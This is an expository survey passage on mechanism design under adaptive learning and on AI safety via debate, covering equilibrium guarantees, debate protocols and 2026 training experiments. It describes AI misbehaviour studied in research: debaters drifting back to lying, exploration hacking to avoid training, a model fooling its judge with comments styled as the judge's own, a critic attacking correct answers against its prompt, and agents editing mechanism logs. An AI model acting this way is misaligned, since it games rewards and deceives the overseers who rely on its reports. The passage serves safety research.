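Which rules can a designer implement if the target has to hold under adaptation? Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, answer this for agents that switch to any message giving them an outcome at least as good, with several agents sometimes switching at once. They identify two conditions:

- Quasimonotonicity. Suppose the rule picks A in one state. If the state changes, and every outcome that was strictly worse than A for an agent is still strictly worse for that agent, the rule must still pick A.
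- No worst alternative. For every agent and every outcome that the rule picks, there is some other outcome that the agent likes strictly less.

Quasimonotonicity differs from Maskin's condition only in how it treats ties. Suppose a designer wants efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Agent 1 prefers X to Y, while agents 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, so both outcomes are efficient. If agent 1 becomes indifferent between them, X is no longer efficient, because moving to Y would help agents 2 and 3 and harm nobody. Maskin's condition still requires the rule to pick X, because X has not fallen below any other outcome in any agent's ranking. Quasimonotonicity allows the rule to drop X, because agent 1 no longer strictly prefers it to Y.

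Adaptation explains the difference. After the change, the messages that led to X are still a Nash equilibrium, but agent 1 can now switch to another message without lowering its payoff, and sooner or later it will. The drift that ruined the mechanism of Abreu and Matsushima helps the designer here by removing an unwanted equilibrium.

The no-worst-alternative condition makes it possible to punish a lone dissenter, which keeps agents at the target. In Cabrales and Serrano's mechanism, a dissenter escapes punishment only by asking for an outcome that would be worse for it than the target if the others were telling the truth. The mechanism grants such requests, so an agent gains from making one only when the others report a false state.

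With at least three agents, quasimonotonicity and the punishment condition together let a designer implement a rule in strict equilibrium, meaning that the strict equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes the rule picks. Quasimonotonicity is also necessary, and so is the punishment condition if every agent can affect the outcome in some circumstances. The same two conditions guarantee that adapting agents end up at an outcome the rule picks, wherever they start.

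Absorbing implementation also requires that agents eventually stop changing their messages. Cabrales and Serrano describe the two conditions as characterising this case too, but their formal result also requires the designer to find a mechanism in which every long-run pattern of play is a single, unchanging set of messages.

These conditions matter beyond this particular model of adaptation because no-regret learners also settle on strict equilibria. If a rule fails quasimonotonicity, no mechanism can have strict equilibria that produce the rule's outcomes and no others. But the results do not show how quickly agents converge, and Cabrales notes that reaching the right equilibrium may be irrelevant if it takes very long.

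### Stability by contraction

When messages are numbers, such as bids or requested quantities, a designer can ask for something stronger. Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, require the agents' best responses to be a contraction. If m and m′ are two sets of messages, β(m) and β(m′) are the best responses to them, and d measures distance, then

d(β(m), β(m′)) ≤ ξ d(m, m′) for some fixed ξ below 1.

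Each round of best responses therefore brings any two starting points closer together, so there can be only one equilibrium. Healy and Mathevet prove that agents reach it under a wide range of adaptive rules, including best responses to an average of recent play.

Suppose each of two agents replies with α times the last number the other sent. The equilibrium is for both to send 0. If both start at 8 and α = 0.5, they send 4, then 2, then 1. If α = 2, they send 16, then 32, then 64, moving further from the equilibrium each time even though it still exists.

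Healy and Mathevet apply the idea to a public good, which everyone uses and pays for together. The designer wants to charge each agent a personal price so that all agents want the same amount and the prices add up to the cost. Healy and Mathevet prove that if each agent sends only one number, no smooth mechanism of the kind they consider can achieve this and also be contractive. With a single number, the mechanism has to let each agent choose a quantity at a price the agent can't influence, which rules out the penalties that could restrain overreactions.

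Their solution arranges the agents in a circle and asks each one to request an amount of the good and guess its neighbour's request. The group gets the average of the requests. When a guess is wrong, both the agent that guessed and its neighbour pay a penalty. At equilibrium all guesses are right and nobody pays, but on the way there the penalties keep agents from changing their requests too sharply.

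This makes the mechanism more complex and requires the designer to know more about agents' preferences. To set the penalties, the designer needs upper and lower limits on how fast each agent's benefit from an extra unit declines. The wider the range of possible preferences, the harsher the penalties must be. Some restriction on preferences is unavoidable, because earlier results by Jordan and Kim imply that no well-behaved mechanism of this type is stable for all preferences.

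### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments with people support the emphasis on stability. In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard designed a mechanism in which agents share the cost of a public good equally and pay a penalty that grows as their messages diverge. If the penalty is small, agents overreact. Suppose five agents each contribute one unit above the equilibrium. Each sees four units too many from the others and cuts its own contribution to four units below equilibrium. In the next round, each raises its contribution to sixteen units above equilibrium.

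A larger penalty discourages agents from moving far from the others. Healy and Mathevet calculate that, with the preferences used in some of the experiments, the mechanism becomes contractive once the penalty parameter reaches 30. This fits the experiments they summarise, by Chen and Plott in 1996, Chen and Tang in 1998, and Arifovic and Ledyard in 2011. Participants did not converge with a parameter of 1, converged very slowly at 10 and converged fast at 30 or more. The slow convergence at 10 shows that contraction is not necessary for convergence. Higher penalties generally produced faster and steadier convergence, but the improvement began to reverse at 260, where agents are so reluctant to differ from one another that the group moves slowly.

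Mechanisms that rely on refinements have a weaker record. Healy and Mathevet cite an experiment by Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas in which participants in an Abreu–Matsushima-type mechanism did not move towards the equilibrium over 14 rounds.

*An experiment on Nash implementation* (Cabrales, Charness and Corchón, 2003) tested a version of Maskin's mechanism with 60 participants at a university in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, the members of a group of three saw the true state, and each reported a state, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. The groups changed every round. The rule always gave one player her least preferred outcome, which violated the no-worst-alternative condition, and that player would lose nothing by lying if the others were honest. Half the sessions added a fine of 100 or 200 pesetas for lone dissenters, in a game that paid between 500 and 1,500.

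| | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that got the designer's outcome | 68% | 80% |
| Groups that played the equilibrium | about 13% | about 20% |
| Honest reports when the rule gave a player her best outcome | 93% | 90% |
| Honest reports when it gave her the middle outcome | 55% | 66% |
| Honest reports when it gave her the worst outcome | 23% | 44% |

The fine had the largest effect on the players with the most to gain from lying, as the theory predicts. But groups usually got the right outcome without playing the equilibrium, because only the player who benefited most and one of the other two had to be honest. The success rate showed no clear trend over the ten rounds. The experiment therefore supports the punishment condition, but not the claim that agents converge to equilibrium and stay there. With larger groups, the mechanism would need all but one of the players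 to agree, so it might not tolerate dishonesty as well.

Penalties also have a drawback while agents are still adapting. Healy and Mathevet describe experiments in which a public-goods mechanism designed for stable learning did worse overall than alternatives with milder penalties and smaller budget imbalances before equilibrium.

### Safe Implementation

In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) include outcomes outside equilibrium in the design problem. For each state, the designer specifies a target and a set of acceptable outcomes. A mechanism is safe for k deviations if it implements the rule and every outcome remains acceptable when up to k agents depart from equilibrium, for any reason. Unlike t-immunity, which protects the other agents' payoffs, safe implementation lets the designer decide what counts as harm.

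A designer may need an unacceptable outcome to keep agents honest. In Gavan and Penta's example, three firms each have a monopoly in their own country. A competition authority can keep things as they are, open the markets, or let the indebted third firm go bankrupt and have the other two take over its market and debts. The firms know whether demand in the third country is low, medium or high, but the authority does not. It wants to open the markets unless demand is low.

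When demand is high, all three firms prefer the status quo to open markets, so they would like to report low demand together. To break up this false report, the authority must offer some firm an outcome that the firm prefers to the status quo when demand is high but not when demand is low. Only the bankruptcy meets this condition. But when demand really is low, a single firm's deviation could then trigger the bankruptcy, which the authority considers unacceptable in that state. If the authority insists on safety, it has to keep the status quo when demand is high as well.

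Gavan and Penta call the general condition comonotonicity. For a rule that picks one outcome per state, it requires that the rule keep picking an outcome that has not fallen relative to the *acceptable* alternatives in the original state, and that the set of acceptable outcomes satisfy a similar requirement. With at least three agents and a stronger form of Maskin's condition on near-unanimous preferences, comonotonicity is enough to make the rule safe against any number of deviations below half the group, so a group of five can withstand two.

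Some safety requirements are too demanding for any mechanism. If the designer accepts only the target outcome after a deviation, it can implement only a rule that picks the same outcome in every state. This is because if no agent can change the outcome by changing its message, the same messages are an equilibrium in every state. Even the modest guarantee that no agent ever gets its least preferred outcome is impossible if agents may have any preferences and there are at least as many agents as outcomes. There is then a state in which every outcome is some agent's worst.

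Suppose the outcome is how much of two goods each agent receives, so the designer can adjust it by small amounts. Gavan and Penta show that, under a standard condition on preferences, the designer can implement almost any rule by letting deviations move the outcome slightly away from the target, and can make that movement as small as it likes. But if deviations barely change the outcome, the deviating agent loses almost nothing. As with Cabrales's small probability ε, an agent that ignores tiny losses then has little reason to stay at equilibrium.

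### Assumptions that AI agents strain

In all these models, a mechanism lists every message an agent can send and fixes the outcome for each combination. In a strict equilibrium, an agent loses by any deviation on that list. AI agents may have options outside the list, such as passing notes through a shared file or editing the log that the mechanism uses. If one of these options gives an agent a higher payoff than compliance, the intended behaviour is no longer an equilibrium, however large the margin was in the original game.

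The designer also has to know which preferences are possible, even if it doesn't know which ones the agents have. Cabrales and Serrano's conditions must hold for every combination of preferences on a finite list. If a model has picked up an unexpected goal in training, its preferences may not be on the list, and the designer may then have no outcome that the model dislikes enough to deter it.

Preferences must stay fixed while the agents adapt. But developers update models and operators rewrite prompts, and if a change alters what an agent is trying to achieve, the group may have to start converging again towards a different target. Without results on how fast agents converge, a designer can't tell whether they will settle before the next update. Even a model that hasn't been updated may not act on stable preferences, since Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied widely with the size of the payoffs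 in its prompt.

Most of the theorems also assume that the agents know one another's preferences, which is unlikely when rival companies run the agents. Cabrales and Serrano extend their results to agents with private information, but the rule must then also be incentive compatible, meaning that no agent can gain by misrepresenting its information while the others are honest.

Finally, these guarantees hold only if a limited number of agents deviate, and copies of one model may deviate together. A mechanism that protects a group of five against two deviations offers no guarantee if three of the agents run the same model and misread the same instruction. If all five are copies, they may also agree on the same false report, and Maskin's mechanism can correct a false report only if at least one agent objects.

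## Debate training: a safety guarantee stated at equilibrium

Debate is a way of training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue about an answer, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy. As with the mechanisms in the previous section, a designer can prove what happens at equilibrium but still has to train the models to reach it. Later debate protocols use different equilibrium concepts, and the choice changes what training has to achieve.

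In the simplest version of debate, two models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one model, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to settle this last point, and doesn't need a full list of pros and cons.

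The proposal depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both models will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and training will be stable around those equilibria. They prove that perfect debaters could help a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in a Go game of limited length. But the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it does not cover training.

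Their experiment doesn't test training the debaters either. A judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters chose their moves by searching through possible games, so the result suggests that honesty has an advantage near optimal play, but not that a model would learn to be honest.

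### How honest debaters could return to lying

Irving and colleagues describe how training might go wrong:

1. Both models learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Once both are honest, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

A small game with invented payoffs shows why an honest equilibrium does not prevent this. Each player is a checker, who is honest and can expose lies, a truster, who is honest but has lost that skill, or a liar. A player's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

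| | Against a checker | Against a truster | Against a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truster | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Liar | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Two checkers are in a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a checker that becomes a truster loses nothing. Trusters can therefore become more common by chance, as unconditional cooperators do among agents that play tit-for-tat. Once more than half of opponents are trusters, lying becomes the better strategy.

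If keeping the skill puts models at a disadvantage against trusters, they have an incentive to lose it. Suppose a checker wins only 45 per cent of its debates against trusters because it wastes words looking for lies that aren't there, giving it a payoff of −0.1 against them. Trusters then beat checkers, liars beat trusters and checkers beat liars, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the only equilibrium, debaters lie about 5 per cent of the time, and learners circle that equilibrium instead of settling on it.

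One remedy is to train each model against a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training. In the example, checking is worthwhile if more than about 5 per cent of the pool are liars. Irving and colleagues warn that a pool may not work, though it may also be unnecessary, since the first version of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, used one and later versions did not. A pool also gives models practice only against lies that earlier models told, not new ones.

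Even if real training did not cycle, it would only get close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the equilibrium would miss some arguments but not mislead the judge on purpose, though they admit this is "far from a solid argument".

### A safety case that needs a global equilibrium

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It makes four claims:

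- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

If the first claim is false, the second doesn't apply to the model the company has. At a global equilibrium, neither model could do noticeably better with any other policy, while at a local equilibrium, neither gains from small changes. If further training brings little improvement, the developer has evidence of a local equilibrium, but this doesn't show that the equilibrium is global.

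The evidence for that further step is weak. Computers can find Stackelberg equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too large for that. Training may also get stuck at a poor local solution. A model may even deliberately avoid trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their argument needs a guarantee that the models have not passed up large rewards this way, and they say nobody yet knows how to provide one.

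One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count this as evidence against exploration hacking. The same test checks half of the definition of equilibrium, namely whether Bob still has a much better strategy against Alice.

### Prover-estimator debate: a Stackelberg guarantee

Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, a protocol that first appeared in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original theorem.

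The protocol addresses a way of winning debates with flawed arguments that nobody can refute. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both she and her opponent, Bob, can use a quick test to find that the number is not prime, so they know at least one of her claims is false. But Bob can't identify the false claim without factoring the number, which could take far too long, so he would lose under earlier protocols.

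In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice picks one to break down further and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The next round, or a human at the end, determines whether she wins the bet. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true, and Alice can gain very little by betting against him.

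The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that earns it the most given that response. Alice is the leader here, as was the inspector who fixed a checking rate in advance.

Let d be the number of levels in the breakdown and ε a small error rate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this kind if:

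- Alice can break the question down into subclaims that she is able to answer correctly;
- the breakdown is stable, so that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe;
- both players are within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of their best payoffs, in the sense the equilibrium requires; and
- Bob can use somewhat more computation than Alice.

Each of the first two conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. Stability is easiest to achieve when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4. In a proof where every step must be right, ρ equals the number of steps.

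These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1 per cent, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/256, although the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. For the theorem to guarantee an accuracy above 95 per cent, training has to bring both players to within about 0.00004 of their best payoffs.

Bob also has to keep up with Alice, because his best response depends on her current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their proof shows that a good enough Bob exists for every Alice, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure in practice, so training has to find him some other way.

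They add that a developer could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had succeeded. This works only if Bob plays close to his best response, since a dishonest Alice might earn just as much against a weak Bob.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on this protocol using reading-comprehension questions. They updated Bob five times as often as Alice. The models either exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that equilibrium incentives do not reliably lead to equilibria that models can learn.

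The result is a reason to worry about training, but it is a poor test of the theorem because the models were not playing the game in the proof. They trained Bob to match the correct answers, not to minimise Alice's reward. Before training, Bob also sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. They argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but they can't establish that with such small models.

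### A protocol with honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she also states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the process repeats on that one. After d levels, a human checks the last subclaim.

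Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. Bob then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims together weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

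For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random will find an error at least a quarter of the time. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, which makes the sensitivity 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn it. The sensitivity is then 50, and Bob can reject her argument without checking any papers.

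Li and colleagues prove two results:

- If Alice's answer is correct, she can find a breakdown that stays within the limit at every level, and she can answer every subclaim in it, she is certain to win whatever Bob does.
- If her answer is wrong and Bob follows the rule, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, and 293 debates have a 99 per cent chance. If each claim had 99 subclaims, a human checking everything would need to make 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only answer questions.

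This guarantee is worst-case because it applies to each question separately. The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice can still be consistently wrong about a few of them.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. This is true for Alice when she can meet the conditions, because she is then certain to win. It is only approximately true for Bob. In a single debate, if he knew which subclaim was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. But over hundreds of debates, he catches nearly every wrong answer by choosing at random, so he has little to gain by doing otherwise.

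The protocol removes the reward for lying that drives Irving and colleagues' cycle. An honest Alice already wins every debate, so even if Bob forgets how to catch lies, she can't do better by lying. A designer can also run Bob's part as an ordinary program, so that his ability to catch lies can't decline. Alice then faces a fixed rule, and each wrong answer lowers her chance of winning by at least 1/64. By the earlier calculation for no-regret learners, an average regret of 0.001 means she gives wrong answers at most 6.4 per cent of the time. If she has to survive 293 debates to win, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent.

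However, this holds only for questions with a stable breakdown that Alice can find and answer. If the correct answer has no such breakdown, she loses immediately if she gives it, while a false answer with an acceptable-looking breakdown might survive up to 63 of 64 debates. With few repetitions, training on these questions could therefore reward lying. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would, but they have not trained any models to test this.

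### The 2026 training experiments

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best evidence from actual training. It used a simpler protocol than the two above. Alice solved a competition-style maths problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and solved 67 per cent of the problems on its own.

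The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the same judge graded her solutions without hearing from a critic. In the other, she received rewards for matching known correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what debate could achieve.

| | Judge without a critic | Debate | Known correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
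| Peak accuracy on new problems | 72.6% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Training runs | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. The 2-point gain is less certain than the published probability of 99.9 per cent suggests, because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up.

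Training was stable only after the researchers had adjusted the game. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value.

To look for cycles, they paired each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and vice versa. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40 per cent. After that, the results were fairly steady, with no clear cycling.

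That is evidence of improvement and a plateau, but not of an honest equilibrium. The researchers compared versions only 5 per cent of the training run apart, so the test could miss a slow cycle. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the final Alice and training a new Bob against her. The researchers did not do this, so a much better reply to her may exist.

Bob did not become honest either. He learned to criticise correct solutions even when his prompt told him to confirm them, and by the end he rarely conceded. He received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, whether or not the answer was right. In Irving and colleagues' game, both models may defend the same answer, but here Bob always gains by attacking Alice's. Full convergence might make Alice's answers reliable, but it would not give Bob a reason to be honest.

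In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. This suggests that Alice can recover from a bad start, but she also recovered without a critic, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate.

Earlier in 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues, in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B debaters with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Alice, who proposed solutions, became more accurate during training, but Bob, the critic, learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, Bob would first agree with Alice and then turn on her in the final statement, when she could no longer reply. The researchers attribute this to the rules, which rewarded Bob for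 every rejection and gave him the last word. If they are right, more training would bring the models closer to an undesirable equilibrium. The graphs come from a single random seed, though the researchers saw similar behaviour with a stronger judge.

It is also unclear how much the second learner contributes. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, approximated training by generating many responses and selecting the best. Improving both sides worked about as well as improving Alice against a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where fixed critics did no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection can only find behaviour the original model already produces fairly often, while training can build up behaviour that was almost absent at first.

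All of these experiments used AI judges, and human judges may respond differently. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefit from hearing a debate in a way that weaker models do not. The maths problems also had known answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was fooled. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, where a developer would see only the rewards. In the runs without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.
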